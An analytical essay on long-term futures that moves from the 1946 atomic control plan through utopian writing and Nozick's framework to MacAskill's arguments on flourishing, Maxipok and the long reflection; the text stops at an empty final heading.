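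The consultants were right about the arms race, the end of the monopoly, the overlap between nuclear power and weapons, and the special role of uranium. If bombs count, they were wrong to suggest that nobody would reproduce the Sun's nuclear reactions on Earth in the foreseeable future, because the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952. This mistake would have done the plan little harm. A hydrogen bomb needs an ordinary atomic bomb to set it off, so anyone who controlled uranium would have controlled both.

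Their faith in denatured fuel was a more serious mistake, and the public trusted it even more. Within two weeks of the report's publication, a group of atomic scientists that included Oppenheimer issued a correction through the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). They explained that denaturing alone could not make a control system safe. A country would probably need one to three years to build plants to reverse the denaturing and process enough material for several bombs, but much less if it already had the plants.

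Denaturing works to some extent for uranium, because fuel with little uranium-235 is useless in a bomb until somebody enriches it again, but it is more or less impossible for plutonium. Zaidi and Dafoe overstate this when they say that denaturing is not technically possible at all. Still, some of the power stations that the consultants wanted to leave in national hands would have been more dangerous than the consultants thought.

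The plan allowed for such mistakes. The Authority was to do its own research and keep moving the line between dangerous and safe activities as knowledge improved. Collingridge later recommended much the same approach of relying less on prediction and making decisions that people can reverse or correct.

The dilemma's implication that early control is easy fits the case less well. In 1946, there was no nuclear power industry to object, and uranium had few commercial uses. But the United States already had bombs, and the Soviet Union was trying to build one. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the tension between knowledge and control goes deeper than Collingridge's sequence of early and late. The consultants' experience supports this, since they knew enough to write a sensible plan when it was already too late to get the two governments to accept it.

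Waiting did make the task harder. In 1947, getting rid of every atomic bomb would have meant dismantling fewer than twenty. By 1959, three countries had more than 10,000 nuclear warheads between them.

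## Descriptions of utopia and how readers respond to them

The London committee of 1787 and the American consultants of 1946 each wanted to change one part of the world and said little about how people would live afterwards. Utopian writers try to describe a whole society, including its everyday life, and readers seldom want to join it. Some of the hostility comes from the history of people using violence to build an ideal society, which some writers take as a reason to aim at an intermediate state instead. But many utopias that never harmed anyone are still unappealing to read about.

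### Dull, homogeneous and alien

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* (2021) that a very good world is possible, but that almost any detailed description of one will sound dull, homogeneous and alien. He had looked for a description of the future that most people would like. Most of the utopias he found were old, and nearly all the modern ones came from fiction.

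Karnofsky's example of dullness is *Walden Two*, a novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner about a commune whose members work four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on activities like music, chess and tennis. Each detail sounds like an improvement on most people's lives, yet Karnofsky pictures himself playing tennis half-heartedly and wondering what it is all for. People get much of their satisfaction and many of their friendships from struggling with difficulties, and even their jokes usually make fun of somebody.

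Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* shows how homogeneity repels readers. In the novel, the state engineers and raises every child, and monogamy has disappeared. Huxley meant this to be horrible, but Karnofsky thinks authors who sincerely try to describe a utopia run into the same problem. When an author describes one way of life in detail, readers imagine everybody having to live that way, and any particular way of life will suit only a small part of the population.

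*Walden Two* also has customs that are simply strange, such as a taboo on thanking anyone personally. Karnofsky suggests that people value many things about their present lives they could not easily list, and feel that something is missing when they imagine living elsewhere. He adds that today's world would probably have sounded horrible to most people a thousand years ago. If so, a society's strangeness is poor evidence that it would be bad to live in.

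George Orwell, writing as John Freeman (1943), explained why utopias seem dull in *Can Socialists Be Happy?*, a Christmas essay for *Tribune*. Dickens's Cratchit family are convincingly happy at Christmas, he wrote, because for once they have enough to eat. He doubted that people could describe happiness except as relief from effort or pain, and thought this was why overworked peasants pictured heaven as endless rest. He argued that utopian writers take a relief that was valuable because it was temporary and make it permanent. He compared them to a man with toothache who thinks happiness consists in not having toothache.

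Orwell mainly criticized H. G. Wells, whose future societies have got rid of war, poverty, disease and overwork. Everyone wants to abolish those things, Orwell said, but hardly anyone wants to live in the society Wells puts in their place. He thought the wish to avoid such a world was one source of fascism. He advised socialists to stop predicting the details. "One often has to aim at objectives which one can only very dimly see", he wrote, and gave the example of peace, which the world wanted in 1943 without ever having experienced it.

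### Karnofsky's survey

Karnofsky took the most appealing descriptions he could find, added some of his own, and showed them to several hundred people recruited through Positly, an online survey service. Every description averaged below 4 on a five-point scale.

The highest-scoring utopia was about freedom. In it, people could do whatever they liked as long as they did not interfere with anyone else's life, and technology had made everyone rich enough to afford whatever they wanted. Karnofsky had not expected it to win, because the respondents were overwhelmingly on the political left. A utopia he had written around government "performed horribly".

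Single features scored much higher than whole societies. In *Visualizing Utopia* (2021), Karnofsky reports that "no one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender" all scored at least 4.5. Orwell had similarly said that readers of Wells's utopias agreed with every feature but did not want the resulting society. Some of the gap may arise because a whole society has more features to dislike. If a description has ten features, and each reader has an independent 10% chance of disliking each one, only about 35% of readers will like all ten.

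The ranking of the descriptions deserves little weight. The highest-scoring description also says that everyone feels happy and fulfilled and has strong friendships, so unless the others included these too, it is hard to know how much of its score was due to freedom. Averages also hide disagreement, since a society that half the readers rated 5 and the other half rated 1 would score 3, the same as one that everyone rated 3. The gap between single features and whole societies is more believable, since none of the descriptions scored close to those three features.

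In *Utopia links*, Karnofsky quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who has a less flattering explanation of why people turn away from utopias. Hanson thinks people praise peace and prosperity because it makes them look good, but really want conflict in which they can rise above others. The survey results fit this theory too, since people can approve of peace in general without giving anything up. But it doesn't explain why readers are put off by communal child-rearing, for instance, which would leave them as free to compete as they are now.

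Karnofsky's own solution was to offer a range of worlds. At one end is the present world without cancer, which hardly anyone could object to or find inspiring. At the other, everybody feels the greatest possible pleasure all the time, which many people would call a dystopia. In one of the worlds between them, nobody has to work for food or medical care, and many people compete to make ambitious art. In one such work, called a "song", the audience lives through decades of a fictional person's life, including a marriage and a divorce, before walking into a bar and hearing the music. Karnofsky doesn't expect any one world to satisfy most readers, but he hopes each reader can find some point on the range that does.

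*Actually possible* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes a similar trade-off. Concrete utopias tend to resemble the present with slight changes, so they understate how much better life could become. "Sublime" utopias, which present a perfect future as beyond our understanding, avoid that mistake but lose substance and emotional appeal.

### Nozick's many communities

An author can also avoid homogeneity by not choosing one way of life for everybody. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) defended a minimal state, whose only functions are to protect people against force, theft and fraud and to enforce contracts. He conceded that this might seem unexciting, and in the last part of the book he tried to make it inspiring by arguing that people could build any number of utopias inside it.

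Nozick started from a thought experiment, which Bader sets out in detail in *The framework for utopia*. Suppose you could create any world, along with its inhabitants, by imagining it. The inhabitants have the same power, so anyone who would prefer a different world can create it and leave. You can't stipulate that they will love yours. If you created a world in which everybody waits on you, the others would soon leave for worlds they liked better. Nozick calls a world stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another that they would rather live in and that they believe would also be stable. Stable worlds are his utopias, and since people want different things, there will be many of them.

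Real people can found, join and leave communities, though they can't create worlds. Nozick asked what single society would be best for Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso, Moses and Hugh Hefner, among others. He also argued, in a passage quoted in the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), that even if one ideal pattern for society existed, it was very unlikely that anyone could design it in advance. Under his framework, a commune can share all its property while its neighbours run a free market. Communities may impose rules that the state may not, because their members have agreed to those rules.

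Bader doubts that this makes the minimal state inspiring to everybody. People who dislike diversity have no reason to admire a patchwork of communities, and nobody can choose to live under a different framework. Someone who wants the whole world to follow one religion may found a religious community but may not force others into it. Bader thinks Nozick has a good answer to this last complaint, since everyone's wishes about their own community can in principle be satisfied at once, but their wishes about other people's communities cannot. Karnofsky objects that freedom to choose is hard to picture, so a utopia that consists mainly of choice isn't very compelling.

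### Leaving, children and the poor

Nozick's argument depends on people being able to leave. If they stay because they would lose too much by moving, or because somebody stops them, their community's survival does not show that they like it. Bader therefore counts a community as a utopia only if its members would stay when they could leave without losing anything and nobody used force. Real communities can't meet the first condition, since people who leave usually lose at least their neighbours.

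The blog post *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* gives the minimal state the job of protecting the right to leave. That could take a lot of work, because officials would have to find out whether members of a closed community were free to go, and courts would have to decide whether to enforce a contract in which somebody had promised to stay for life. In *E pluribus plurum, or, how to fail to get to utopia*, Kukathas (2012) rejects Nozick's claim that the framework is the same thing as the minimal state, and the work of protecting exit is one reason to think he is right.

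Children do not choose the community they grow up in, and their parents may never tell them about any other. Nozick wrote that someone must make sure they learn of the alternatives, but he did not say how. *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children*, a post on the same libertarian blog, argues that the state would rarely need to step in. Communities have to trade, so parents would have to teach their children useful skills, and trade would bring in news of the outside world. Children whose parents still failed to teach them could sue once they became adults. But a community can trade through a few trusted members and keep everyone else at home, and adults who have learned nothing about the outside world are unlikely to sue.

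The objection about poverty is harder to answer. The minimal state gives no help to people who can't support themselves. Wolff, in *Robert Nozick, Libertarianism, And Utopia*, thinks critics exaggerate when they say such people would starve, because others could give to charity or form communities that share their wealth. But he doubts whether such communities would last, a concern he takes from the philosopher Peter Singer.

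Suppose ten people share their income equally. Two of them earn 200 each and the other eight earn 50, so everyone receives 80. The two high earners could more than double their income by leaving, and the other eight would then receive 50 each. If two people with no income then joined, each share would fall to 40. Some high earners would stay out of principle, but the community would have to rely on such people or stop those who leave from taking their property. Wolff concludes that Nozick's framework, which Nozick offered as an answer to homogeneity, would in practice lead to something like capitalism before the welfare state. If he is right, society would eventually become homogeneous under the framework.

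Karnofsky's favourite of his own utopias has a similar design. Each citizen starts in a waiting room with four doors to different worlds, and chooses a door and a rule for reconsidering. For example, a citizen can choose to forget the waiting room and find themselves back in it after ten years. Most of the objections to Nozick don't apply, because Karnofsky assumes that return is guaranteed and that there is enough wealth for everyone. Children are still a difficulty, because people in some of the worlds raise families.

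### Does imagining a better society make people act?

An appealing utopia might motivate people to improve their society, or it might be a substitute for trying. In *Functions of Utopia*, Fernando and colleagues (2018) first surveyed 341 people in the United States and Britain. Those who thought more often and more favourably about ideal societies were more willing to work for change, but they also found daydreaming more appealing. This could just mean that imaginative people do more of both, so the researchers ran two experiments.

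In the first study, 201 Americans answered questions about their own society. Three of the four groups had just written about their idea of a perfect society, and the fourth had not. Those who had averaged 4.76 out of 7 on a scale of willingness to donate, volunteer, talk to friends and otherwise work for change, compared with 4.34 for the others, a fairly small difference of 0.34 standard deviations. Their satisfaction with society was 0.45 standard deviations lower, and their belief that the system was fair was 0.50 lower. Their interest in escapism did not differ significantly.

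The comparison group in that experiment had written nothing, so writing itself might have caused the effect. In the second experiment, with 197 Americans, the comparison groups wrote about an ordinary day or about present society, and imagining a utopia still made people more critical and more willing to act. But participants who described present society before their utopia were no more willing to act than the comparison groups.

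The paper's combined estimate of the effect on willingness to act is 0.66 standard deviations, but that includes the survey, which partly reflects what sort of person thinks about utopias. The first experiment's estimate of 0.34 is a better guide. Both experiments were rather small, with only a 56% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.30, and they measured what people intended to do rather than what they did. Participants also invented their own utopias instead of reading someone else's, so the results don't show whether publishing a utopia would motivate its readers.

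*Collective futures* (Bain, Hornsey and colleagues, 2013) examined which features of an imagined future are linked to support for the change that would bring it about. Across eight studies, 595 participants imagined the year 2050 after a change such as success against climate change, looser abortion laws or legal marijuana. They rated how that society would differ from today's in areas such as crime, inequality and technology, and in people's character and values. Only the expectation that people would be warmer and more moral was consistently associated with support for the change in the present. Raw Story's *Scientists find visions of a benevolent future society motivate reform* (2013) adds that expecting better technology also mattered for climate change, and expecting less crime for marijuana.

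Orwell would probably have liked this result, since he thought the real aim of socialism was human brotherhood rather than comfort. But the findings are correlations, and people who already favour legal marijuana may expect good things of a society that has it. Paul Bain, who led the research, told Raw Story that the finding "cuts both ways", because opponents can argue that a change would make people worse. Kindness is also not enough to make a society attractive. Everyone in William Morris's *News from Nowhere* is kind and reasonable, but Orwell found the book melancholy.

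Later experiments on climate change partly support the 2018 findings. People who imagined a good future were more willing to act than people who did a neutral task, apparently because imagining it gave them hope. Kashima and Fernando suggest in *Utopia and Ideology in Cultural Dynamics* that dystopias can also guide people by giving them something to avoid. The climate experiments found mixed evidence for this. They too measured intentions.

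### Unattractive descriptions and wrong ones

A description can put people off a society that would be good to live in, or attract them to one that would not. Surveys of readers can detect only the first problem. Karnofsky gives the example of sexual norms, which have moved some way towards those in *Brave New World*. A description of today's norms might have horrified someone 300 years ago, but he thinks the changes have done more good than harm. They came gradually and let people make different choices, and those who want monogamy can still have it.

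The description that won his survey may have the opposite problem. It lets parents choose their children's education without explaining what a child can do about a bad choice, and its only answer to poverty is that everyone can afford whatever they want. Readers may like it partly because it leaves these things out. The British abolitionists' picture of freed people still working on the sugar estates may have looked attractive in London, but it was wrong in a similar way.

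Better writing or more choice might make a good society sound more attractive, but wouldn't correct a wrong description of one. Karnofsky would prefer that people improve the world through many separate decisions, which they can change if the results are bad, rather than pick a utopia and build it. If all goes well, he expects the result to be far better than anything we can now imagine. Some philosophers think this approach is still risky, because a future that nearly everyone found pleasant could lose most of its potential value.

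## The argument that the best futures are a narrow target

In the *Better Futures* essays of August 2025, MacAskill argues that a society as rich and free as the one that won Karnofsky's survey could be safe and happy for millions of years and still miss most of the value available to humanity. He wrote two of the essays with Fin Moorhouse, his colleague at Forethought, a research group that studies how the world should prepare for superintelligence. If they are right, improving the futures in which humanity survives could matter about as much as making sure it survives.

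### Survival times flourishing

MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell treat the expected value of the future as roughly S × F. *Surviving* (S) is the chance that humanity gets through this century without an event that makes the long-run future almost worthless. *Flourishing* (F) is the average value of the future if humanity does get through, as a share of the best future it could feasibly achieve.

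In MacAskill's working example, S is 80% and F is 10%, so the future is worth 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the best one. Making survival certain would raise this to 10%. Raising F to 12.5% while S stays at 80% would have the same effect. On these numbers, a fairly small improvement in the futures where humanity survives does as much good as eliminating all risk of extinction or permanent ruin this century.

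The inputs are assumptions, and the conclusion depends heavily on them. The first three rows below use pairs of numbers from the essays. The fourth assumes that humanity has about a 50% chance of surviving but would do very well if it survived.

| S | F | Gain if survival were certain | Gain if flourishing were perfect | Second gain ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
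| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| 50% | 90% | 45 points | 5 points | 0.1 |

In the last row, the potential gain from survival is nine times as large. MacAskill's own estimate of F also changed at least fivefold in three years, because he thought about the arguments rather than because he had new data. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022) he put it below 1%. He later raised it to nearly 10%, then settled on 5–10%.

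The simple model also ignores a connection between the two numbers. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. Somebody who prevents a catastrophe should be 95% sure that the world is badly run, because most catastrophes happen in badly run worlds. On average, the future they save is worth only 1.9% of the best one, instead of the 10% given by averaging the two values of F.

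The case is weakest on whether anyone can do much about F. MacAskill and Trammell guess that the problem of flourishing is about 100 times as large as that of survival and 10 to 100 times as neglected, but 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on. Taken literally, these guesses would make work on flourishing about 100 times as valuable as work on survival. They conclude only that the two are roughly comparable in value, so they presumably don't trust the guesses much either.

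### How one mistake could lose most of the value

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill explain why they expect futures to fall short of the best ones unless people deliberately try to reach them. They use a scale on which extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. A future above 0.9 is near-best, and one above 0.5 is "mostly great". They place a future on the scale by comparing it with a gamble between the best future and extinction. For example, a future is worth less than 0.5 if a coin toss between those two outcomes would be better than having that future for certain.

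The paper acknowledges that its conclusion isn't intuitive. It implies that a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction is better than a guarantee of any one of many futures that sound wonderful. The paper adds that taking such a gamble with other people's lives could still be wrong.

Their test case is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people. These people can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, war has ended, the Earth is a natural paradise, and animals hardly suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that even this society could make a disastrous moral mistake without noticing, for example about:

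- **Population.** If additional happy lives make the world better, a society that stays near the Sun wastes nearly everything. But on some theories only lives above a certain level of welfare add value, and a vast population of short or mildly happy lives could be worse than nothing.
- **Digital minds.** Conscious software might greatly outnumber humans. If people treat it as property, most of the minds in existence could have much worse lives than they might have had. If they give it votes, it could soon outvote them, and anything distinctively valuable about human ways of living might disappear.
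- **Wellbeing.** A civilisation could fill space with machines in a state of permanent bliss. If a good life also needs friendship and knowledge, this would be nearly worthless. If only bliss matters, a civilisation of friends and scholars would be the waste.
- **Space.** If whoever arrives first can keep a star system, a few people might end up with most of them. Equal shares would give many to people who squander them. Some environmentalists would want humanity to leave nearly all of them alone.

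In many of these cases, no cautious choice is acceptable on every reasonable moral view. Another part of the argument is that serious moral mistakes are normal. Slavery often did not seem wrong at the time, even to its victims. On this view, the suffering of farmed animals today may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing.

One mistake could matter so much because value may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. A society that scores 0.8 out of 1 on each of ten factors would then be worth 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 0.11. One that scores 1 on nine factors and 0.1 on the tenth would be worth 0.1. In the paper's toy model, five factors each take a random value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the average future is worth only 0.03, and just one in a thousand is worth more than 0.48.

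The argument depends mostly on multiplying the ten factors. If value were their average instead, the first society would be worth 0.8 and the second 0.91. The authors defend multiplying with the example of a person who has everything except freedom from chronic pain or severe depression. Such a life may well be closer in value to an ordinary life than to the best one. But a life can lack many things without the rest of it being spoiled, and it is hard to say which kind of flaw a future society would have.

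The toy model also assumes that the factors are independent. If a society that is wise about one question tends to be wise about the others, good futures are much more common. In the extreme case where all five factors always have the same value, about 13% of futures are mostly great, compared with less than 0.1% when the factors are independent.

### Theories that make the target narrow

The size of the target also depends on how value grows with resources. Under total utilitarianism, twice as many equally happy lives are twice as good, and humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would therefore achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. A larger society would also have to use its resources in almost exactly the right way. The best use might be a planet that flourishes for ages or a brief experience of bliss on a computer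 the size of a sugar cube, and nearly every other use might be far worse.

Somebody who finds this absurd might object that value has an upper limit, and that common-sense utopia is already most of the way to it. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that most theories with a limit are demanding too. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilisations, humanity's contribution is a tiny part of the total. Doubling that contribution would still roughly double its value, as it would under total utilitarianism.

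If the limit applies only to what humanity adds, the result depends on how the theory treats bad things. Suppose the theory scores good and bad separately, with a limit on each. If a happy society around one star gets halfway to the upper limit, then by symmetry, misery around one star gets halfway to the lower limit. A civilisation spread over 10²² stars would then lose half of the possible value if there were misery around just one of them.

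The paper finds only one kind of theory that makes the target wide. It sets a low limit on how much value humanity can add, and it subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit. A civilisation with a fair amount of suffering can then still be mostly great. But the theory has a strange consequence if a million galaxies of misery are exactly balanced by enough galaxies of happiness, so that the whole is no better than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would then make the whole mostly great.

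The survey is useful, but counting theories does not show how likely each one is to be true. The demanding theories also have strange consequences. Total utilitarianism, for example, ranks a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction far above a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Anyone who is confident that this ranking is wrong has a reason to doubt the theory. The survey also leaves out views on which some futures can't be given a numerical value, although according to the paper, most people's views are probably like that.

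Uncertainty about which theory is right makes decisions harder still. Suppose someone gives equal weight to three theories. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 on two of them and 0.0001 on the third. The average is 0.53, which barely counts as mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this method because a theory like the third would lose influence whenever astronomers discovered that the universe was bigger than they thought.

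They then compare two plans. The cautious plan has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious plan has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. Simple averaging strongly favours the cautious plan. Under a second method, the two plans are about equally good, and a third strongly favours the ambitious plan. Two people who agree about the odds and about how seriously to take each theory could therefore still choose opposite plans if they use different methods.

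The scale can also mislead. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a co-author warned that a future worth 0.00001 sounds barren but could be like the present world with all the harm and pain removed.

### Whether people would converge on the right values

People often hit narrow targets when they aim at them. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, but engineers routinely build aircraft. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether future people would aim at the best outcome. If most people with power came to hold the right values and act on them, nobody today would need to specify the target.

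Some evidence supports this hope. People with very different worldviews already agree that health, wealth and freedom are valuable, and attitudes to slavery, democracy and women have improved over the last few centuries. Superintelligent advisers could also correct many of the factual and logical mistakes behind moral disagreements.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this is enough. Health and money are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree about them without agreeing about what they are for. Some agreement also results from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 because the US government pushed it to, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the countries that abolished slavery under British pressure in the same category. Much past progress also came about because mistreated people demanded it, and neither chickens nor people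 who don't yet exist can do that.

Greater wealth might make people more generous, because they tire of luxuries before they run out of good causes to fund. But billionaires in 2025 owned about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they gave away only about $50 billion a year. Some very rich people may also have selfish wishes that are hard to satisfy, such as owning as many galaxies as possible.

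The main argument is a dilemma. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so alien that people who learn them don't care, or choose not to learn them. If there are none, people who start with different values have little reason to end up in exactly the same place. To do so, even two committed utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. The argument is persuasive if the target is as small as *No Easy Eutopia* suggests, but much weaker if rough agreement is enough for a mostly great future.

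### Bargaining between different values

Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in bargaining, which could work even if only a minority had the right values. They imagine a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait on it. He owns a tiny share of the world's wealth, but he can get most of the coins because their owners would rather have his money. In the same way, a majority that wants common-sense utopia could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to a minority of total utilitarians, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted.

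This bargain works because the majority has little use for the other galaxies. Two groups that both want every galaxy, for different purposes, have much less to offer each other. Bargaining therefore helps least if the right moral theory resembles total utilitarianism, which also makes the target very narrow.

Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat them unless he gives her what she wants. Suppose people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out such threats. If good and bad weigh equally, the future loses only two percentage points of its value. If bad things weigh 100 times as much, the future is worse than extinction. It isn't clear that any legal system could reliably prevent this. Bargaining also does little good if a handful of people hold all the power, since the right values may not be represented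 among them.

### How lock-in could happen this century

A common objection to work on flourishing is that the effects of anything people do now, other than causing or preventing extinction, will fade over thousands of years. MacAskill replies that extinction is less of an exception than it seems. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would probably build a civilisation eventually. If none did, he sees about an even chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect which civilisation lives here rather than whether there is one.

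He also argues that AGI could make values and institutions permanent. Rulers have always died, and their successors have wanted different things. A government could prevent such changes by training an AGI to enforce a constitution and giving it control of the machines that do the work of the police and army. The government would store copies of the AGI in several places and occasionally restart the original to check that later versions had kept the same goals. MacAskill compares this to bringing back the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain what the US Constitution means.

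The same result could come about in other ways. A dictator might live indefinitely, or fill the government with digital copies of himself. A regime could design its future citizens, human or digital, to approve of it, so that it would have little need to suppress dissent. People might use technology to make their own beliefs unshakeable. Star systems may be so easy to defend that their first owners could keep them forever.

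A government would not need all of these tools at the start. If it could secure its power for ten years, it could use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He notes that a regime has a chance of lasting forever only if its risk of collapse keeps falling fast enough. Even a regime with a constant 1% risk of collapse per century would almost certainly be gone within a million years.

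MacAskill thinks lasting effects of this kind are reasonably likely this century. He guesses that the variance in how good the future could be will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. When he was writing, the forecasting website Metaculus put the chance of AGI by 2045 at 77%, but that forecast covers only whether the main tool for lock-in will exist. Permanent lock-in also requires that rulers can give an AI exactly the goals they intend, and that no rival or change of heart ever undoes it. Lock-in could still do great harm without being permanent, for example if a bad regime lasted ten thousand years.

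### The dispute over Maxipok

Nick Bostrom proposed that people who want to do good impartially should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He called this rule Maxipok. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (January 2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi reject it because it gives no weight to improving a future that is already OK.

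The main example is a world in which terrorists could use advanced biological weapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but it would also make civilisation permanently more authoritarian and 5% less valuable. If survival without this government is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Maxipok still implies choosing the government.

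Maxipok would still be good advice if nearly every possible future were either close to worthless or close to the best. Bostrom has suggested something like this, arguing that many good civilisations would gradually approach the best course. MacAskill and Assadi reply with the example of an immortal dictator, whose society could be anything from terrible to ideal depending on what the dictator wanted.

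The narrow-target argument partly supports Bostrom's case for Maxipok. If the best uses of resources are vastly better than all others, most futures will be close to worthless and a few close to the best, as Maxipok requires. MacAskill and Assadi reply that groups with different values may share the resources. If one group controls a tenth of them and uses them in the best way, the future could be about 10% as valuable as the best one, which is neither close to worthless nor close to the best.

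Critics have replied that lasting losses of this kind already count as existential catastrophes. If a society locks in values that limit the future to 10% of what was possible, it permanently and drastically loses potential. That meets Bostrom's definition, so anyone who follows Maxipok should try to prevent it.

This is a good reply to much of *Better Futures*. MacAskill and Trammell count humanity as surviving unless the future is within 0.1 percentage points of worthless, so they treat the 10% future as a failure to flourish. They admit their dividing line is awkward, because it puts some AI takeovers and coups on each side. Under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, however, being certain of 10% is not a loss if the future's expected value was 8% beforehand.

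The reply doesn't work in the case of the world government, however, since a 5% loss isn't drastic. Any cut-off would have a similar problem. If an OK outcome had to be worth at least half as much as the best one, raising the future from 49% to 51% of the best outcome's value would count in full, while raising it from 5% to 45% wouldn't count at all. Critics could avoid this by calling every lasting loss a catastrophe, but Maxipok would then just mean making the future as good as possible.

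The two sides could still support many of the same policies. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that major treaties on digital rights and space should lapse unless governments renew them, and that governments should temporarily ban claims to resources in space. Neither policy requires anyone to know what the best future looks like. MacAskill thinks committing to a particular vision now would be a great mistake and proposes aiming instead for viatopia, a state of society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be.

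## Viatopia and the long reflection

Viatopia developed from the long reflection, an older proposal by MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord for a period of safety in which humanity works out what it values before making irreversible choices. People have reason to want one if they think that the best future is a narrow target and that nobody yet knows where it is. Critics doubt that humanity could reach such a period, sustain it or learn much from it.

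### Ord's three stages

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord made the long reflection the second stage of a three-stage plan. Humanity would first reach "existential security", where existential risk is low and stays low. It would then reflect on what it wants, and only afterwards try to achieve its potential. In passages quoted by the economist Robin Hanson in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (Overcoming Bias), Ord says we should be confident in the broad shape of our aims before taking any bold step that could lock in much of the future, such as redesigning human biology.

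The main argument for waiting is that people have often been confident and wrong about morality. MacAskill's example is Aristotle, who was brilliant and deeply committed to ethics but defended slavery. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes an interview in which MacAskill imagines perhaps 10 billion people debating what is valuable for 10,000 years, a tiny part of the billions of years humanity might last. Other suggested lengths range from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to a million years.

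Humanity would have to be extraordinarily safe to complete a reflection that long. *What is existential security?* points out that even a very low annual risk makes catastrophe almost certain eventually if it stays constant. At a risk of one in a thousand per year, humanity would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. For a 90% chance, the annual risk would have to average about 1 in 95,000. Ord puts the risk for this century at one in six, or roughly 1 in 550 per year, so the annual risk would have to fall by a factor of more than 170.

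MacAskill's version in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), as quoted at length in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, relies more on experiment and less on discussion. Different societies would try different ways of living, and people would migrate fairly freely between them. Where people chose to move would be some evidence of which societies were better. International rules would stop any country from becoming powerful enough to conquer the rest, and settling other star systems would wait for many centuries.

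### Getting there and staying there

Stocker's main objection is that humanity may have to make the big decisions before it is safe enough to start reflecting on them. Eliminating the risk of nuclear war might require a world government, or a single power that held all nuclear weapons, and whether to create either is the kind of question the long reflection is meant to consider. MacAskill also hoped that people with enhanced minds might take part, but someone would first have to decide to enhance them.

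On the political part of this, Ord thinks a world government could itself increase existential risk, and he prefers the bare minimum of binding international rules. The American plan of 1946 was an attempt at something like this, but the two governments that mattered could not agree on it. Stocker is right that some momentous choices would have to come first, but they need not all be irreversible. Governments can let a treaty expire, for example, much more easily than they could undo a change to human nature.

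The pause could also fail because somebody breaks it. If the first group to settle the galaxy would gain enormously, waiting makes sense only while everyone else waits, and the more likely somebody is to cheat, the less a group gains by waiting. Stocker thinks only authoritarian institutions could prevent cheating for 10,000 years.

He also considers whether computers could complete the reflection quickly. By one estimate, all human thought so far amounts to about 10³⁶ operations, and a planet-sized computer could perform a million times as many (10⁴²) every second. MacAskill now thinks superintelligence might make the reflection short. That would greatly reduce the temptation to cheat. But as Stocker says, people would still have to build the computer, and they could make a disastrous choice before it was finished.

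Hanson objects that irreversible change is ordinary. Many small choices that push in the same direction can change a society so deeply within a few decades that going back would be extremely hard. Preventing this for centuries would require much more intrusive control than preventing a nuclear war. People might also come to see a static world of discussion as ideal. If ending the long reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever, which would make it a lock-in itself.

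This is a strong objection to freezing society, but Ord proposes to delay only bold steps that could lock in much of the future. The spread of the car, for example, was hard to reverse but didn't determine how people will live in a thousand years. Somebody would still have to decide which steps to delay, and a slow drift in values might matter more than any single project.

*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises the concern that people would reason worse if nothing tested their ideas. In war and commerce, people who misunderstand the world suffer for it. Without such pressures, ideas might spread because they are fun to believe or make people look good. In an economy that doesn't grow, one person's gain is another's loss, so people would use moral arguments to claim a larger share. The essay acknowledges that MacAskill does not clearly rule out growth. It also points out that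 his plan could undermine its own test, because a country that attracted many migrants might reach its population limit and have to turn the rest away.

The essay recommends that humanity reflect while the economy grows and people spread to other stars. Letting the economy grow in the meantime seems sensible, but if the first owners of a star system can keep it forever, as MacAskill fears, settling space is among the things most worth delaying.

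### Half as good as the best

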